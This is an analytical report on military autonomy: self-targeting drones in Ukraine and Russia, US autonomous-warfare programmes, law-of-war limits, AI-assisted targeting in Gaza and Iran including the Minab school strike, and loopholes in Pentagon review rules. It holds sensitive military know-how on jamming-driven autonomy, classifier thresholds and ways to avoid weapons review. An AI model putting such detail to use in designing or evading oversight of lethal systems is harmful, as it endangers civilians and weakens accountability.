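CSIS reports even larger gains. It puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. In the example above, reaching 80 percent would require every lost-link flight to hit. If the CSIS figures are right, the software must also help flights that keep their link, probably by making up for unskilled pilots. But the figures come from an interview-based study, and a hit may only mean landing within a "reasonable radius", so they are better evidence that the improvement is large than of its exact size.

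Terminal guidance helps only if the operator can see the target before the link fails. If the software can lock on from one kilometre away but the picture cuts out at two, the operator loses the picture too early to select a target. In 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. An army in that position can send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is little use against a moving lorry, or let software find the lorry. Jamming therefore creates pressure to automate the choice of target as well as the steering.

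To resist jamming while keeping the pilot in control, both armies also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to block. The Institute for the Study of War describes this as a pivot away from machine vision, which was developing too slowly. But the cable adds weight and limits range, so it isn't much help for a strike 150 kilometres behind the front.

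Ukraine has reasons besides jamming to make its drones more autonomous. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS found that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which matters to an army short of trained crews.

### Ukraine in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In December 2024 its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The attack drew wide attention as the first of its kind, but people controlled the machines remotely. CSIS concluded that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that swarms were still limited to small experiments.

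The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, reached a similar view in June 2025. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". But the institute also described exceptions already in combat trials. Ukraine had tested a "mothership" drone that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to its minister for digital transformation, find and strike targets autonomously. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that selected targets without an operator's approval. The 2025 assessments are therefore best read as judgements about what was common and reliable, since both armies were already trying more autonomous drones.

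### Ten thousand Hornets

In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), the defence journalist David Axe dates large-scale AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for mid-range ones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly that year. By August, Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, according to a ministry statement reported by LB.ua (2026). The ministry wants the technology on every drone at the front.

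*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publication Janes, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets in Russia in three months, or roughly 110 a day, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This is the largest number reported for a single weapon. The Hornet is American-made and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, grew out of a venture founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

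Both claims come from one unnamed defence source. The total is plausible, since Axe writes that Ukrainian industry makes tens of thousands of mid-range drones a year, but it is a count of munitions used, not of hits. Rozouvan also quotes a Russian security source, via the state agency Tass, who said that most of the attacking drones flew autonomously. This is weak support for the claim about targeting, because that source was describing pre-programmed routes, which don't require AI to choose anything.

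The harder question is what the AI does on a Hornet flight. Ukrainian official descriptions point in different directions:

- Drones such as the Hornet can "independently identify targets" in the last kilometres, according to the ministry's account in Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine says middle-strike drone operations are increasing pressure on Russian military infrastructure* (2026).
- An operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square. On-board systems then take over, mark a valid target automatically and guide the dive, according to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press.
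- A human operator makes the final decision on both the target and the attack, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

These statements could all be true if the software proposes a target and an operator confirms it while the link still works. They could also be true in a looser sense if the ministry counts sending a drone to a particular square as the human decision. The Hornet would then choose among the vehicles it found there, and most definitions would class it as an autonomous weapon. No public source establishes which is normal practice, and it may vary with the jamming on a given day. Ten thousand Hornets are good evidence that on-board guidance is now routine, but not that Ukraine routinely leaves the choice of target to software.

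### The "Terminator mode" test

Ten self-targeting drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, but the attack became public only in June 2026. Kokhanovskyy, the developer behind the claim, described it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

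The drones had cut their links, so nobody watched the attack through their cameras. People inferred the deaths later by sending piloted drones to look. The town was one of the most heavily contested on the front, so something else could have killed some of the dead. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the technology. But an embassy event would be an odd place to invent a test that contradicts Ukraine's official position. The test probably took place in some form, but the number of deaths and the software's part in them are unproven.

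It also doesn't contradict the more cautious assessments of 2025. A single trial with ten drones shows that somebody was willing to try full autonomy, but it shows little about whether it worked well enough to use again. Ukraine has evidently kept trying. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that the country had tested drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

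### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented case is a small Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian investigators in The New York Times that August, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The investigators said people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it was meant to find its exact target, most likely propane tanks, without further help.

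Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six Molniyas, none of which was transmitting. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The software was unencrypted, so investigators could see the stored terrain images and, they said, code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

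The evidence about the drones' hardware is stronger than the evidence about their software. Times reporters saw wreckage from two drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The company doesn't sell the product in Russia, but resellers make it widely available. However, neither drone was the one that killed three people, and a missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering. A drone that matched terrain and then dived on fixed coordinates would have no antenna either. Unlike that drone, one that picked its own target would need target-recognition code, and only Ukrainian officials and experts have described such code. They are on one side of the war, though an ordinary Russian attack on civilians would have been an easier story for them to tell.

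Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That careful wording is fair. The drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, so the deaths show that an experimental drone can fail to reach its target in a city and kill whoever is nearby. That kind of failure is more ordinary, and perhaps more likely to recur, than software selecting three people as targets, which the deaths don't show.

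Russian forces chose to run these trials in a populated place. Ukraine says the tests began in May, and local air-defence officers say the targets have included petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. It isn't clear why Russia picked these targets, but one possible reason is that fixed objects with a standard shape are easy for a classifier to recognise.

### Other Russian drones

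Russia's more conventional approach resembles Ukraine's. Its Tyuvik light attack drone, which entered serial production in May 2025, homes in on a target that an operator has already chosen. According to the Institute for the Study of War, in May 2025 a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert also described a group of six Russian drones with coloured wings, each with a Jetson module, a laser rangefinder and a range of up to 80 kilometres. These drones reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval.

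If that account is right, Russia was using self-targeting drones more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. But the account relies largely on what a Ukrainian expert could learn from the hardware, which is better evidence of what a drone can process than of what its software was allowed to do.

### Libya, Turkey, Israel and China

Before these reports, the incident most often cited as a possible first autonomous attack on people took place in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had "hunted down" retreating fighters with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

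Many news stories went further than the panel and reported that a robot had killed people by itself. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 was in an autonomous mode when it attacked, and it didn't name anyone killed by one. The manufacturer, STM, had stressed autonomous features in its marketing but later said that the drone can't attack unless an operator selects the target and gives the order. The case is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not of how anyone used it.

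Since the 1990s, Israel has had a weapon called the Harpy that finds its own targets. It circles an area, detects enemy radar signals and dives on the source. Because it follows the radar's own transmissions, it doesn't need a trained classifier. This makes it much more reliable than a camera-based system that has to tell a military truck from a delivery van. Israel also reportedly used a swarm of small drones in Gaza in 2021 to help find and attack fighters, but it is unclear how much the drones did by themselves.

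China bought Harpys in the 1990s and later displayed a similar weapon of its own. In 2020 a state-owned company released video of a truck launching a swarm of small attack drones from tubes. Such demonstrations show that the drones can launch and fly together, but reveal almost nothing about how well they work under jamming. China also hasn't fought a recent war in which outsiders could have observed them.

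### America's drone programmes

The United States has spent heavily on cheap autonomous drones, with limited results so far. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of them within two years. The programme struggled to meet its targets, and in September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failed tests. Late that year the Pentagon moved the work to Special Operations Command, where it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to DroneXL (2026).

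In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion of this would go to one group for 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received for 2026.

This money is a poor measure of autonomy, despite the group's name. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training, so much of it could be spent on drones that people fly by remote control. But the Pentagon is also looking at what has worked in Ukraine. A photograph with Rozouvan's article shows a demonstration of the Hornet that US Marines hosted in California in July 2026.

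The military's organisation for autonomous warfare has grown along with the budget. By May 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had announced a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing command, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with its version of the annual defence bill, which would create a separate command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

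On 30 September Hegseth adopted the larger idea and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that runs operations for a region or a type of warfare. Hegseth also wants each armed service to set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

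An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach an initial ability to operate. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the command's mission as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The command would also have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to organise and equip its own forces.

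Most of what it needs depends on Congress:

| Requirement | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the command | Congress | Needs a new law |
| Start-up money | Congress | Depends on a bill that may not pass |
| Commander | President nominates, Senate confirms | Pentagon's choice due by 7 January 2027 |
| Buying and service-like powers | Congress, at least in part | Talks with Congress due by 31 December |

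Funding looks like the command's weakest point. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, of which $1.15 trillion would go through the normal yearly process, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The other $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority. The command's start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt in late October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

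If Congress doesn't legislate, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to "delegate available authorities as necessary". That might be enough to open a headquarters and start giving instructions to the services. But Hegseth can delegate only the powers he already has as secretary, which don't include creating a combatant command or spending money that Congress hasn't approved.

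## Can autonomous weapons obey the law of war, and who answers for their errors?

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to attacks with any weapon. Its main rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but its central rules bind them as customary law.

As in interrogation, the law binds people and states rather than their tools. The question is therefore whether the people who launch a drone can keep its attacks lawful.

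### What the law requires of an attack

- **Distinction:** Attackers may target only fighters and military objects, such as tanks, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. They may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
- **Proportionality:** An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage.
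- **Precautions:** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the law protects the target.

A classifier can handle the easiest part of distinction, which is recognising military equipment. Tanks look unlike most civilian vehicles, and air-defence radars are rarely civilian. People are harder to classify because their status depends on what they are doing. A civilian who plants a bomb loses protection while doing so, an army medic in uniform normally keeps it, and a farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep. A camera can show the rifle or the uniform, but these are only clues to whether the person may lawfully be attacked.

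### A soldier who surrenders to a drone

Suppose a drone searches a trench for soldiers, using a classifier trained on uniforms, helmets and rifles. One soldier sees the drone, drops their rifle and raises their hands. The law now protects this soldier, as long as they don't fight or try to escape. But they are still wearing the uniform and helmet, so the classifier may classify them as a target.

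Developers could add a second model to detect surrender. Training it would take many examples of people surrendering to drones, which are probably scarce compared with footage of tanks. The model would also have to recognise a soldier who lies still, waves a cloth or is too badly wounded to lift their arms. On a heat camera at several hundred metres, a soldier raising an arm to surrender could look the same as one throwing a grenade.

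Tracking software makes a late surrender especially dangerous because it follows a stored pattern without interpreting it. If a soldier raises their hands five seconds before impact, the drone will hit them unless a model that detects surrender is still running or a pilot with a working link steers the drone away. Human pilots have sometimes accepted surrenders. In Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its crew dropped a note telling him to follow it. It would be hard to build software that could improvise as the crew did.

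Someone also has to decide how high the model's estimated probability of surrender must be before the drone spares a person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone encounters 1,000 soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. With a low threshold, it spares 90 percent of those surrendering but also 5 percent of those still fighting. Raising the threshold reduces the share of fighters spared to 1 percent, but also reduces the share of surrendering soldiers spared to 60 percent.

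| Setting | Surrendering soldiers attacked, out of 20 | Fighters spared, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 49 |
| Strict | 8 | 10 |

An army that wants to win has a reason to choose the strict setting, and a stronger one if enemy soldiers learn that raising their hands turns the drone away. There seems to be no public test of how well any drone recognises surrender. Until there is one, it is hard to see how a commander could lawfully send an unsupervised drone to hunt people where some may surrender.

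### Weighing harm and checking the target

Proportionality is harder still for a classifier to judge because much of the relevant information is not in the image. Software can estimate a blast radius and count the people in view, but the image doesn't show who is indoors. The military value of destroying a lorry also depends on the battle, and is far higher if the lorry is carrying shells to a unit about to attack than if it is carrying laundry.

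A commander can do some of this weighing in advance, for example by allowing attacks only on tanks, only in one wood and only for the next half hour. That could work reasonably well on a stretch of front empty of civilians. In a city, civilians might move into the area minutes after the commander has decided it is clear.

Software could help with precautions by comparing sources, suggesting a smaller weapon or waiting until a street is empty. But it must first identify objects correctly. In data from 2024, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions, according to Air Force Times. Newer models are probably better. Still, these figures measure only the identification of objects, which is easier than deciding whether the law allows an attack on them.

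### Could a machine be more careful than a frightened soldier?

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. A guard who sees a car speeding towards a checkpoint may have three seconds to decide whether to shoot, and waiting could be fatal. A machine has no life to lose, so its designers could make it wait until it had more evidence. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites a review by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who think the debate about autonomous weapons tends to play down human limitations.

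This argument is serious, and the fair comparison is with real soldiers, who sometimes panic. But the guard at the checkpoint is the wrong comparison for most drones. A remote pilot is already some distance from the target, so removing the pilot removes much less fear than replacing the guard would. Many deadly errors also come from bad information rather than panic, and a machine's lack of fear won't stop it from attacking the wrong building if its map is outdated.

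The benefit also depends on whether an army uses its advantage to be more careful. It could program a cheap drone to wait for certainty, or accept more mistakes and launch more drones. No public data compare the civilian deaths caused by autonomous and piloted drones in similar conditions, so the claim that machines would kill fewer civilians is still a hypothesis.

### The freedom to hold fire

Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa think autonomous weapons could be objectionable even if they follow the rules better than people do. They accept for the sake of argument that the weapons may be more precise.

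The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is bathing in a river, but may also decide not to. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this freedom is central to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. Autonomous weapons, they write, "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". Shany and Shereshevsky would therefore require meaningful human control over lethal weapons. They find some support for this in the general principles of the law of war, and more in human rights law.

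An army could program restraint into its weapons, for example by forbidding attacks on soldiers who are bathing or asleep. This would save lives, but only in situations that somebody had foreseen, and few armies seem likely to write such a rule for lawful targets.

Another reply is that the argument rules out too much. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference can't see anyone bathing, yet few people think artillery is unlawful for that reason. Supporters of human control can answer that someone decided to fire at that place at that moment. With a drone that hunts any soldier in an area for an hour, nobody decides whether to attack the particular person it finds.

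The most difficult objection concerns civilians. Suppose that over a month human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians but spare five enemy soldiers out of mercy, while machines would wrongly kill two civilians and spare no soldiers. Insisting on human control would then save five soldiers but lead to eight more civilian deaths. Someone who values dignity for its own sake might accept that, but it would be hard to explain to the civilians' families. Shany and Shereshevsky's position is much easier to defend if machines turn out to be only slightly more accurate.

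### Following one mistaken strike

Critics also worry about a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine could cause an unlawful death for which nobody is to blame. For example, a unit might send a drone to destroy military lorries in a five-kilometre square. If the drone's classifier mistook a lorry carrying food aid for an army one, the drone might kill three aid workers.

The operator launched an approved weapon into an area a superior had chosen. War crimes generally require intent, although some courts have accepted recklessness, meaning the accused knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. An operator who reasonably expected only army lorries had neither state of mind.

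The commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But the operator committed no crime, and a drone is not a subordinate who can commit one. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for example for sending the drone near a known aid route despite poor test results. Shany and Shereshevsky note that some lawyers have proposed extending commanders' liability to autonomous weapons.

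The developer may have finished the classifier years earlier without knowing where anyone would use it. A criminal case against the company looks weak unless it hid a known defect. The families could sue, but American law, for example, often protects contractors who followed the government's specifications and warned it of known dangers.

The best answer to the claim that no one is accountable is that the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, without anyone having to prove criminal intent. However, an honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the law of war. Even if it does, foreign courts usually can't hear a claim against the state, and international courts normally need its consent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", a separate system under which states would have to compensate victims of autonomous weapons.

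The gap is therefore mainly in punishment and enforcement, and it also exists when people operate the weapons. In 2015 a crewed American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime, because its investigation found that they had not known the building was a hospital. Autonomy would probably make such outcomes more common, because fewer people would know anything about the particular target.

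### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of the wartime evidence concerns software that recommends targets to people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected members. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

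The officers said a check of a sample had found errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on it wrongly. The officers also said reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

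The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The descriptions of the software may differ less than they seem to, since a database can also rank people. The important disagreement is about how carefully people checked the names, and no outsider has been able to inspect the records.

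In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war, letting officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in many strikes. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. The report supports part of what the officers told +972, but not their figures on Lavender's errors. It also shows that much of the danger to civilians came from limits that people set.

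Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that such systems have essentially automated targeting, even though they fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. He considers human approval of a list to be supervision, but calls how much anyone investigates each target "a separate question".

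### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States used similar software on a large scale in 2026. Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons to use against them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By September, more than 100,000 people were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

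Accounts of what the language model Claude did are less consistent. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "target identification", among other things. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic likewise told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists.

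These statements are compatible if Claude picked out sites in intelligence data and other software or people turned some of them into targets. But Claude would still have had some influence over what the military attacked. The company's source had an obvious reason to describe Claude's role narrowly.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 teams had split 1,000 targets equally and worked the whole day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. This is only a rough indication of the pressure, because planners had probably prepared many targets earlier. But when targets are prepared early, the intelligence on them can go out of date.

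### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 people killed, including 123 children. Iranian state media had earlier put the total at 168. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but early military assessments indicated that American forces had hit the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

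The school building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Air Force Times cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separated the two by 2016. American records still listed the site as military. The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (micaherfan, 2026), a summary, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

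The original error was therefore an outdated record, and planners can make such mistakes without AI, as the Belgrade embassy bombing showed. But AI may have helped the error go undetected. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the site in its recommendations and some personnel trusted those recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not in this case.

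CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders, saying that senior officers bypassed database warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. This seems to conflict with the claim that Maven failed to flag the problem. Both could be true if another program warned that a file was old but Maven did not detect that the file contradicted recent images. It matters which is right, because better software would fix a missing warning but not a commander's decision to ignore one.

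In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Later reporting is consistent with blaming people for the bad record and the decision to strike, but concluding that AI had no part would be too simple.

It is fairly well established that the intelligence was outdated and that people took part in the targeting. There is no credible report that software ordered the attack. It is plausible that Maven recommended the site, but that claim rests on unnamed sources in one investigation, which other outlets repeat. It is unknown whether planners would have chosen the school without Maven, what the final reviewer saw, or how long the reviewer had. There is also no public evidence that Claude handled this target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's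 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "a human made that final call, not Claude", but that does not settle whether Claude contributed earlier.

### Who answers for Minab?

Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the findings. Someone can intend to hit a building without knowing that it is a school, so a criminal case would depend on what the people involved knew or chose to ignore.

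The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny having accepted the risk. This argument is strong if commanders ignored warnings, but weaker against a junior analyst who saw only a file that listed the site as a "naval base".

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", but after the strike it added tools that re-check intelligence for inconsistencies.

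Minab involved no autonomous weapon, so the responsibility gap associated with such weapons does not explain why nobody has publicly answered for it. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. A Senate committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases them. A commander who knowingly ignored warnings could probably be held legally responsible, but only if prosecutors can see the evidence and are willing to use it.

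### Speed and verification

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. Critics there warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Supporters see the speed as a reason to use the software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the claim that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. A faster process can catch a missile launcher before it moves and could also free analysts to check targets more carefully. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have revealed the Minab error, since the school had its own website.

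Suppose such a check flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets. If an analyst needed half an hour for each of the 50 flagged targets, the review would take 25 hours, or five hours for a team of five. That is a small delay for a campaign planned over weeks, but it could be too long if the target is a launcher about to fire. An army could require the full check for buildings and other fixed targets and allow a faster one for moving targets.

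Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The new checks will help only if they use information that the original target file did not and commanders act on the results. If commanders can dismiss a warning to save time, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab, a more accurate warning may not change much. A stronger safeguard would block a strike on a fixed target until a named officer had looked at a recent image and recorded why the warning was wrong.

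## What rules do armed forces set for themselves?

Most of the practical limits on military AI come from armed forces' internal rules, which might, for example, require somebody to look at a recent image before a strike. The law of war forbids attacking a school, but it doesn't specify how accurate a classifier must be or who has to test it. Armed forces settle those questions in their own policies, which can be much more detailed than a treaty. But the officials who have to follow these policies can often waive or rewrite them.

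The United States publishes an unusually detailed policy on autonomous weapons, so its process is the easiest to examine.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has used this phrase since 2012, but the 2023 version still does not define "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association. The standard does not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision that this phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

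The vagueness is defensible. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone that hunts people needs much closer supervision, so a single fixed rule would probably be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone. But the vagueness also leaves reviewers to set the standard in practice, and they don't publish their decisions.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and know how to switch it off. Testers must try the system against an enemy that adapts. The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no number for what is acceptable.

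### Who reviews a weapon

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

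Before development, they check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and a completed legal review. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects, such as missiles, in attacks that are very fast or very large.
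- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer might.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or software that is not a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

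In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

Little is public about how often officials use these rules. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). After the 2023 revision, an official said the process had started but that the details were classified. The lack of reviews up to 2019 could mean that the Pentagon was cautious about building weapons that would need one, or that every weapon it wanted qualified for an exemption.

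Since then, the defence act for 2025 has required periodic reports to Congress's defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Notification should make it harder to use them quietly, but neither requirement guarantees that the public will learn of waivers.

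### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol.

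Lawyers typically ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and whether a specific treaty bans it. The answers rarely change for a rifle, but for a drone with a classifier they depend on error rates, which can be low in open farmland and high in a city. A lawyer can therefore approve the drone only for conditions like those in the tests, and retraining the classifier may make the earlier test results out of date.

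States need not publish these reviews or let anyone else check them. It is also disputed whether article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. Such software is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but an army that relies on it to choose what to bomb has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

### One drone through the American process

Suppose an American company makes a drone that can attack rocket launchers. In one mode, an operator picks the target from the drone's video. In the other, the drone searches a five-kilometre square without a radio link and attacks any launcher it finds. An Army unit wants 500 of these drones.

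The Army first has to classify the weapon. The hunting mode makes it autonomous, so it needs senior review. If the company delivers the drone without that mode, the Army can record it as semi-autonomous and skip the review. If the company then added the mode in a software update a year later, the update would need senior review under the directive, but somebody in the Army would have to recognise this and submit the drone. A Pentagon working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

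The Pentagon could also avoid the review before development by buying a finished product, because the directive says "formal development" begins at a set point in a Pentagon programme. If a company designed the drone with its own money, senior officials might not see it until it was nearly ready for use and expensive to change.

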